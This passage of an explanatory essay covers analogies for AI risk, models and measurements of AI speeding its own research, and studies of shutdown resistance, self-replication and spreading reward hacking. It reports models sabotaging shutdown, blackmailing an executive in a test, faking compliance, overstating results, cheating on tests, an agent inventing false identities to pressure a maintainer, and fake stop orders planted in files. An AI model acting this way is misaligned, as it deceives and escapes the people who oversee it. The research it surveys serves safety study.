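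Hanson replied in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He defines an abstraction as a description that leaves out some details to emphasize others, and its value depends on its purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need properties like its length and the mass of its head, and you can ignore its colour. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its colour and texture. A hammer may resemble a mask in colour and texture, which is relevant to decorating but useless for estimating the effort of carrying it around. So Hanson thought it unhelpful to dismiss a comparison as superficial without saying what it was for. He thought that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for predicting the effects of machine minds, and that these made the arrival of humans, farming and industry relevant precedents.

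Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asking how anyone knows which details to leave out. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very annoying to carry. People see this at once because they can imagine fitting the pin into a toolkit. They choose the abstraction by thinking about causes. He argued that someone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has nearly settled the conclusion before offering any evidence.

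He illustrated the difference with Socrates. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Another predicts it from the poison's effect on the junctions between nerves and muscles, and could do so without having seen a poisoning.

Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and people can only understand new things with abstractions they learned from older ones. He said his own abstractions had an advantage because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. A reader added that Yudkowsky's preferred category, "optimization process", was also very broad.

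Yudkowsky was right that the choice of features depends on a causal picture. But a causal picture of a machine that doesn't exist yet can be wrong for a long time before anyone finds out, and Hanson's abstractions had at least been tried on real cases. Both arguments count against treating fire or fission as a general model of AI. Hanson would ask what the comparison is for. Fire is useful for thinking about response times but useless for predicting whether a system will resist shutdown. Yudkowsky would ask which mechanism AI shares with fire or fission. His own comparison of self-improvement with the Chicago pile also has to identify a shared mechanism.

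Neither could run the relevant experiment in 2008. Researchers can now observe agents directly, so they have less need of either Engelbart or uranium.

### Rogues, disasters and the people responsible

Physical comparisons at least avoid describing software as a criminal. The neuroscientist Anil Seth complained in August 2026 that language such as "going rogue" "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". According to *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), Seth said that people naturally use such words because the systems are so complicated. He added that in a recent case involving Anthropic's models, the agents had simply done what people told them to do.

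The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that an agent in one of its tests had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and that such behaviour had appeared without specific prompting. People may still have been ultimately responsible, because an agent can carry out a task they set by a method nobody asked for. But the lack of specific prompting makes it less likely that the agent just followed orders.

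It is clearer to say that the agent created false identities to try to get its code approved than to say that it "malfunctioned". The first description gives a goal and a method without assuming that the agent has feelings. "Malfunctioned" would also avoid suggesting wickedness, but it would hide the most important fact about the case, which is that the false identities served a purpose. Any comparison with fire would hide that fact too.

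Seth's complaint also bears on who gets blamed. Ahmed argues that talk of rogue agents suits the companies that build them, because it makes humans seem less responsible. The AI researcher Kate Crawford calls the general problem "accountability laundering", in which designers, companies and users can each suggest that somebody else was in charge. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's scientific foresight service, had earlier warned that describing AI in human terms could tempt people to blame the machine when the fault might lie with whoever gave it a task it shouldn't have had.

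Calling AI a natural disaster could make this worse, because nobody is to blame for an earthquake, while a rogue employee's employer might share the blame. The word "wildfire" is ambiguous, since lightning starts some fires and people start others, including the one at Hermits Peak. Comparing AI to an industrial accident would keep the useful idea that harm needs no malice, and still allow readers to ask who designed the vessel and who decided to run it without backup cooling.

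### Whether metaphors change what people want done

This matters more if word choice can change people's opinions about policy. The best-known evidence is Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast favoured policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly favoured social reform. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

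In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was similar, at 71% to 54%. The effect disappeared when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word. In another version, people chose what to investigate further, and the metaphor made no difference if it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

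Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, looked for this effect in four experiments. They added a neutral version, in which crime was simply a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor, even in the largest experiment, which had 1,026 participants. In two of the experiments they also asked for people's opinions beforehand, and those participants became more favourable to enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word they had seen.

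Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to interpret one of the possible answers differently. People had once rated neighbourhood watch schemes as slightly closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer, they found a gap of about five percentage points, both in new data and in part of the data from Steen and colleagues. Under the old classification, the combined data had shown a gap in the opposite direction. They also ran a cleaner experiment in which 521 people chose between more police patrols and better education. In the "beast" group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group.

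That last result is the better evidence because it avoids the disputed answer, but it only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The effect is probably real but small. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011 that a metaphor could matter more than party allegiance, but in the later experiment 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times the one between the metaphors.

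These experiments were about crime, and an opinion that people form after reading one paragraph may not last. *From tools to thieves* (2025) is about AI, but it asked members of the public for their own metaphors to learn how they see the technology, so it can't show whether a metaphor changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same account of an AI incident, described as a wildfire, a rogue agent or an industrial accident, and asking what the government should do. They would need to include a neutral version, and to recruit well over a thousand readers because the effect is likely to be small.

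Metaphors might influence law and policy more than they influence survey answers, because officials work with them for years. In *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each tends to emphasize to policymakers. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison leads to different conclusions about what the laws of war allow. The US military came to treat the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land and sea. Maas reports that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Cases like this suggest that metaphors can shape policy, but officials may also choose a metaphor because it fits a policy they already want.

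Maas's collection lists fire as a benefit, grouping it with electricity and the internal combustion engine as a technology with uses almost everywhere. It lists nuclear weapons as a strategic asset that states compete to own. So a minister who hears AI compared to fire may think every household should have it, and a comparison to nuclear technology may lead the minister to decide that the country needs more of it.

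Maas holds that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for a slogan, but an argument by analogy draws a conclusion, which can be false. He also warns that an analogy may leave out a key trait of the technology. The comparison with fire and fission leaves out planning. People prepare for wildfires by training crews and clearing firebreaks, and for fission by controlling the material and testing the shutdown rods. These are reasonable models for some AI precautions, such as rehearsing a response or tracking powerful chips. But publishing a wildfire plan doesn't make the next fire worse, whereas an AI system that can plan might read the precautions against it and evade them.

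## Whether AI capability can grow like a chain reaction: models and measurements

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with the Chicago pile because he worried about growth in capability. If AI does part of the research that produces better AI, each improvement may help produce others. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he asks what the average multiplication factor, k, of such a process would be. A tiny change in k decides whether a pile's reaction dies out or keeps growing, and a small advance in AI's ability to do research might make a similar difference.

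Yudkowsky himself saw the main weakness of the comparison, which is that each improvement has to be a new invention. Calculus helped people solve many kinds of problems, but nobody could repeat Newton's steps to get another calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky thought an observer could still estimate an average if improvements set off others regularly enough. Some readers doubted that this amounted to a prediction, since he had no tested model like Fermi's.

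A commenter later objected to the comparison because a reactor's fuel, which determines k, is separate from the neutrons that multiply, so adding neutrons doesn't change k. In the simplest models of self-improvement, a single quantity, intelligence, both drives the growth and is what grows. The commenter suggested that ignition is a closer match, because a fire needs enough heat to sustain itself and then produces more. The strongly cooled chemical tank behaves this way, since it settles at 10 degrees above its surroundings unless something heats it past 20. AI might likewise need people to bring it to some level of research ability before the feedback could continue without them. Ignition is the better comparison, but it doesn't show what that level is.

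### How long each doubling takes

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more recent version of the argument, using a measurable quantity, the efficiency of AI software, in place of separate discoveries. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

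Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find. To double efficiency, the researchers must multiply the total research done so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. With twice as many researchers doing it, the time needed changes by a factor of

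2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so growth speeds up. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The table covers ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
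|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2 days | 15 months |

The threshold for r is 1, as it is for k. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas AI with r below 1 keeps improving, with each doubling taking longer than the last. The ten doublings would take 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05. In this model, a small change in r near 1 matters less than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, at least until many doublings have passed.

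Forethought, a research organisation, gives a best estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Those are the lowest and highest values in the table, and they correspond to outcomes from near-stagnation to a thousandfold gain in little over a year. Forethought drew partly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found values between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI. Forethought put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, rising to about 75% if AI also designed better chips and about 90% if robots built the chip factories as well. But new chips take many months to reach data centres, and new factories take years to build. The estimates also do not account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

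Under the simple formula, an r above 1 produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is about four and a half years in the table's example with r = 1.2. Few people expect that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the formula omits the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Sound from a loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach a microphone 30 metres away, so the howl of feedback builds in steps. The steps in AI research are longer because training a leading model takes about three months. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth may be faster than exponential for a while but can never become infinite, however much each generation gains.

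On that analysis, capability would plausibly grow exponentially while people do the research, and the growth rate would then rise as AI takes over and shortens the generation time. Once the generation time stops falling, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, and would eventually level off. Even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

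### Whether a shortage of computing power slows the research

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They might do less than that, because they need chips to run experiments. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the research but doubling either one alone multiplies it by only 1.41. With the number of chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and r has to exceed 2 before growth accelerates. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before. This example shows how much depends on the assumption about experiments, but applying the same discount to Forethought's 1.2 would count the problem twice, because that figure already refers to intellectual work alone.

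If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, the limit is stricter. For example, if researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for results that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole project only ten times faster.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provided evidence on this dispute in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current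 acceleration to help from AI, though they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the investigators analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

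Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Capability depends on computing power as well as ideas, so new ideas may have to arrive two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess to about 10. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's number depends on an assumed formula, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity.

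If Cotra is roughly right, the shortage of computing power already has a large effect, since ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. That does not settle whether the shortage will stop the pace from rising further. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson, who helped estimate r, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubled pace also counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless the supply of chips grows faster too. A few days earlier, Davidson had made the stronger claim that the result ruled out strong versions of that view.

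The result doesn't test the limit Davidson finds more plausible, a cap at several times today's pace. Some useful algorithms may also emerge only when companies train larger models, in which case thousands of small experiments would not find them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way".

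Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and greater investment.

In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an index, and he may have used the term loosely to include any help from AI. The results from Anthropic and Google may also both be correct, since one company could be getting more help from its models than the other. And a modest speed-up, such as AI making Google's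 progress 20% faster, might not be visible in a few noisy points on a chart.

### Tests of models on research tasks

METR also measures models directly, by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

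*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Growth used to be slower. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year.

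The faster growth needn't come from AI improving itself. *METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation, which is that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, its use of that power can't keep growing faster than the total, so progress should slow in 2026 or 2027. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, but that doesn't yet refute the explanation.

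The models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble choosing what to research next. If AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes but can't identify which experiments are worth running, the speed of research will still depend on people.

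*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it, and the reanalysis could not rule out such an error. For instance, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

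Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests are a poor guide to ordinary work. He compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, he estimates that the METR trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes of human work) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of capability, and some of the real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Still, with a gap this large, we can't safely assume that an AI with a one-day horizon can do a day's research. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but those four months cover only about one doubling on the METR trend.

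Epoch AI came closer to testing the feedback itself by checking whether a model can invent a new way to train models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI agents tried to match the gains from a technique that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

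This is good evidence that those models could not do the whole job alone, and it fits METR's findings on judgement. But the test covers only one invention, which was successful. Many human researchers presumably tried other ideas in the same period and published nothing comparable, so a fairer comparison would give a human team the same goal and budget. The test also goes out of date quickly, because new models learn about the invention from their training data.

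Models that fail as independent inventors can still speed up people who supply the ideas, so Epoch's result doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. But Epoch's result does affect how we use r, because the formula describes what happens once AI does all the research, while the speed-ups that companies have measured so far come from people and AI working together.

### Steady growth or a runaway?

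The doubling time stays the same under steady exponential growth but keeps shrinking in a runaway, even though the supply of chips and human researchers grows no faster than before. A single drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could be one step in a long acceleration or a one-off change to a faster steady rate.

Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth could look alike for about a year. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will be 10 times as long after one year and 100 times as long after two. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months but each later one takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, as doublings of software efficiency would at r = 1.2, horizons will be 15 times as long after one year, which is hard to tell from 10 with data this noisy. After two years they will be about 2,500 times as long. The difference would be obvious by then, but most of the growth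 that people wanted warning of would already have happened.

Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Another measure, on which models work without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks that adding the unreleased models rules this out.

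*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even clean data on growth over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, unless one assumes a particular formula for how growth continues. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach infinity in a finite time if that pattern continued, even though its growth looks explosive. Returns above the threshold are still some evidence for a runaway, and returns below it are some evidence against one.

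The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A further problem with time horizons is that a model that never failed on the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite horizon, yet might still be bad at inventing things.

So the existing data can't settle whether r is above 1. They show rapid exponential growth on checkable tasks and, at Anthropic, a probable contribution from AI to its own improvement. Three kinds of measurement would help more than another point on the time-horizon chart:

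- How long each company takes to go from one generation of models to the next, for both initial training and later reinforcement learning.
- How much research a team produces with and without AI, using the same number of chips.
- Whether the doubling time keeps falling once growth in spending and staff is taken out.

Companies hold nearly all of this information. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

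### Months to respond, or less

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, and people could still control systems a hundred times as capable as those that first worried them, they would have about two years to act. The factor of a hundred is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure or how to define it. But even a tenfold margin would allow a year, which is far longer than anyone had to respond to the Slammer worm and long enough to test models, restrict computing power or possibly pass a law.

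Investigating also takes time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, about 70% of one doubling time. If AI research ran ten times faster, the doubling time would fall to about 11 days, and an equally long investigation would span seven doublings. Its findings would then describe systems less than a hundredth as capable as the latest ones, by whatever measure was doubling. This is the problem of Wiener's bottle factory, where the owner's information lagged too far behind production.

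The three months it takes to train a leading model could slow growth enough for people to keep up, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. A company could stop and test at each training run. That works only while progress depends on full training runs. Companies can adjust an existing model much faster, and they can rewrite the software around it faster still. Forethought's theoretical upper limit is about 100 times the recent pace, at which effective computing power for training would double every day or so.

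Capability also increases in steps. A company may finish a model several doublings ahead of any public model and use it internally for months, so people who judge progress by public releases have less time than the smooth curves imply.

The number of copies of a model can grow quickly even when capability grows slowly. A model that took three months to train might start running on another server within about an hour. A company that reviews its models every quarter therefore still needs automatic limits on how many copies its agents can start overnight.

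## Tests of whether AI models resist, replicate and spread bad behaviour

A limit on how many copies an agent can start is useful only if the agent doesn't tamper with it. The formal arguments about shutdown start from an assumed goal, so they don't establish whether trained models would tamper with such a limit. Since 2025, researchers have tested what models do when somebody is about to switch them off. Others have tested whether models can copy themselves, and whether agents learn to cheat from one another.

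### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a few easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it kept working by interfering with the shutdown. Thorstad describes the fullest version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

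That isn't very surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. The results with explicit instructions are more informative. When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task only reduced the figure to 67%. It fell to 2% when the user added that the instruction took priority over all others.

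BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that the models Palisade tested resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem because most developers would put the instruction in the system prompt.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a version in which a language model steered a robot dog around a room with a shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it. Ten trials are too few to give a useful rate, so the physical experiment is mainly a demonstration.

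### Were the instructions unclear?

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) proposed a more mundane explanation. The two Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the experiment and read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting. They concluded that the model had conflicting instructions from the same user, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and could not tell which took priority. They then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

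| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; the shutdown warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allow a shutdown, which takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

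They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except going straight ahead with the shutdown as a failure. Even an attempt to hand in the answers early counted, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other runs.

The last row is good evidence for their explanation. Once the model had finished its problems, shutting down could not interfere with them, and Gemini always complied. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In BlueDot's small independent replication, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. But even if a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would matter for a model that people run millions of times a day.

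Readers of the article disagreed about what the result meant. One argued that it confirmed the theory of instrumental goals, because the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish their tasks, and the clearer instruction only outweighed that reasoning. On this view, developers can explicitly forbid resistance to shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that if people can set a model's priorities in plain words, they can tell it to put human approval above any task. He worried more about a model with lasting goals of its own, and thought this experiment provided no evidence of one.

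Both sides accept that most of the behaviour comes from trying to finish a task. This supports the modest argument about Russell's coffee-fetching robot, but it is not evidence of a general drive to survive.

Eagerness to finish a task explains other experiments less well. In 2025, Anthropic had models read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to blackmail the executive. Another reader of the DeepMind article pointed out that most still did so when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims as they did. Anthropic could not tell whether this came from self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at two University of California campuses in which models disobeyed orders that would have shut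 down another AI. The shutdown was itself part of the task, so eagerness to finish can hardly be the whole explanation.

### Newer models and more ordinary interruptions

The pattern Palisade found was still appearing in late 2026. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the Chinese group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning, but in 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for but could not alter, found interference in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with additional guardrails around the model.

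In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey requests to stop in a setting closer to ordinary work than a maths quiz. They took recordings of agents doing programming jobs, inserted a request to stop at one of ten points, and asked a model to respond. They used six kinds of request, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere in the company. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

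Without the signature, the models stopped much less reliably. On the harder set of tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. An unsigned order to stop could come from anyone, so ignoring it isn't always wrong. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake orders in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. If an agent can't check who is giving an order, changes that help its owner stop it may also help strangers do so.

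In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the order's signature and found it valid. Many agents explained that the task came first or was nearly done. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, postponed one shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like clumsiness than resistance. In 77% of the failures in the tests without signatures, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for more time.

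Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates with a broader definition of self-preservation. They wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept replacement or report its own error. They counted arguing and stalling as self-preservation, as well as blocking the outcome. Across 15 models, self-preservation occurred in 26.4% of runs, and in 70% of those the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of the cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it never took the promised step.

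Resistance also varied with the threat. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced deletion and 12% when they faced only restrictions. They resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, at 64%. In Biyani and colleagues' main tests, it failed to stop in at most 1.1% of cases on any set of tasks. The tests measure different behaviour under different pressures, so both figures may be right, but neither is a general measure of how often Gemini resists shutdown.

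Researchers can reduce the ambiguity with a better control. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision about replacing an AI system twice. In one version the model plays the system in use, and in the other it plays the proposed replacement. A model that recommends whichever system it is playing can't be judging on merit alone.

### Which parts of self-copying models can do

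To spread to other machines without help, even a model that resists shutdown would have to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own files, start a copy elsewhere, and keep that copy running. The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in RepliBench (2025), using 20 families of tasks. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the families, or on nine when given the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and copy files that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

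A high success rate on each part doesn't imply a high success rate on the whole task. An agent that succeeded at each of the four parts 80% of the time would complete all of them in only 41% of attempts. With two tries at each part, the figure would rise to 85%, but every failed try could leave a trace that somebody notices.

Later tests show progress, but these gaps remain. *SOCK* (2025) tested eight models on copying tasks in a controlled command-line environment, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairs. In November 2026, Concordia AI still found only a limited ability to self-replicate in DeepSeek V4 Pro, though that model is less capable than the leading ones. Earning money also remained difficult for models in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days online to make as much money as it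 could. It made nothing in four runs. None of these tests shows whether the newest models can pass identity checks.

Most such tests tell the model to copy itself, so they measure ability rather than inclination. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead gives agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy demand, where making copies may help but nobody asks for them. This is closer to how unwanted copying might begin, but the results are harder to judge because starting another copy is often the sensible way to handle heavy demand.

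### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behaviour can also spread among agents that are already running, without anyone copying them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code would fail it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

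Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of each other's work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teams started cheating even without a planted cheater. A third of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

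Catching the cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat copied it. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Where a cheat had been accepted, a later note saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

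The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished.

### Does the cheating have a multiplication factor?

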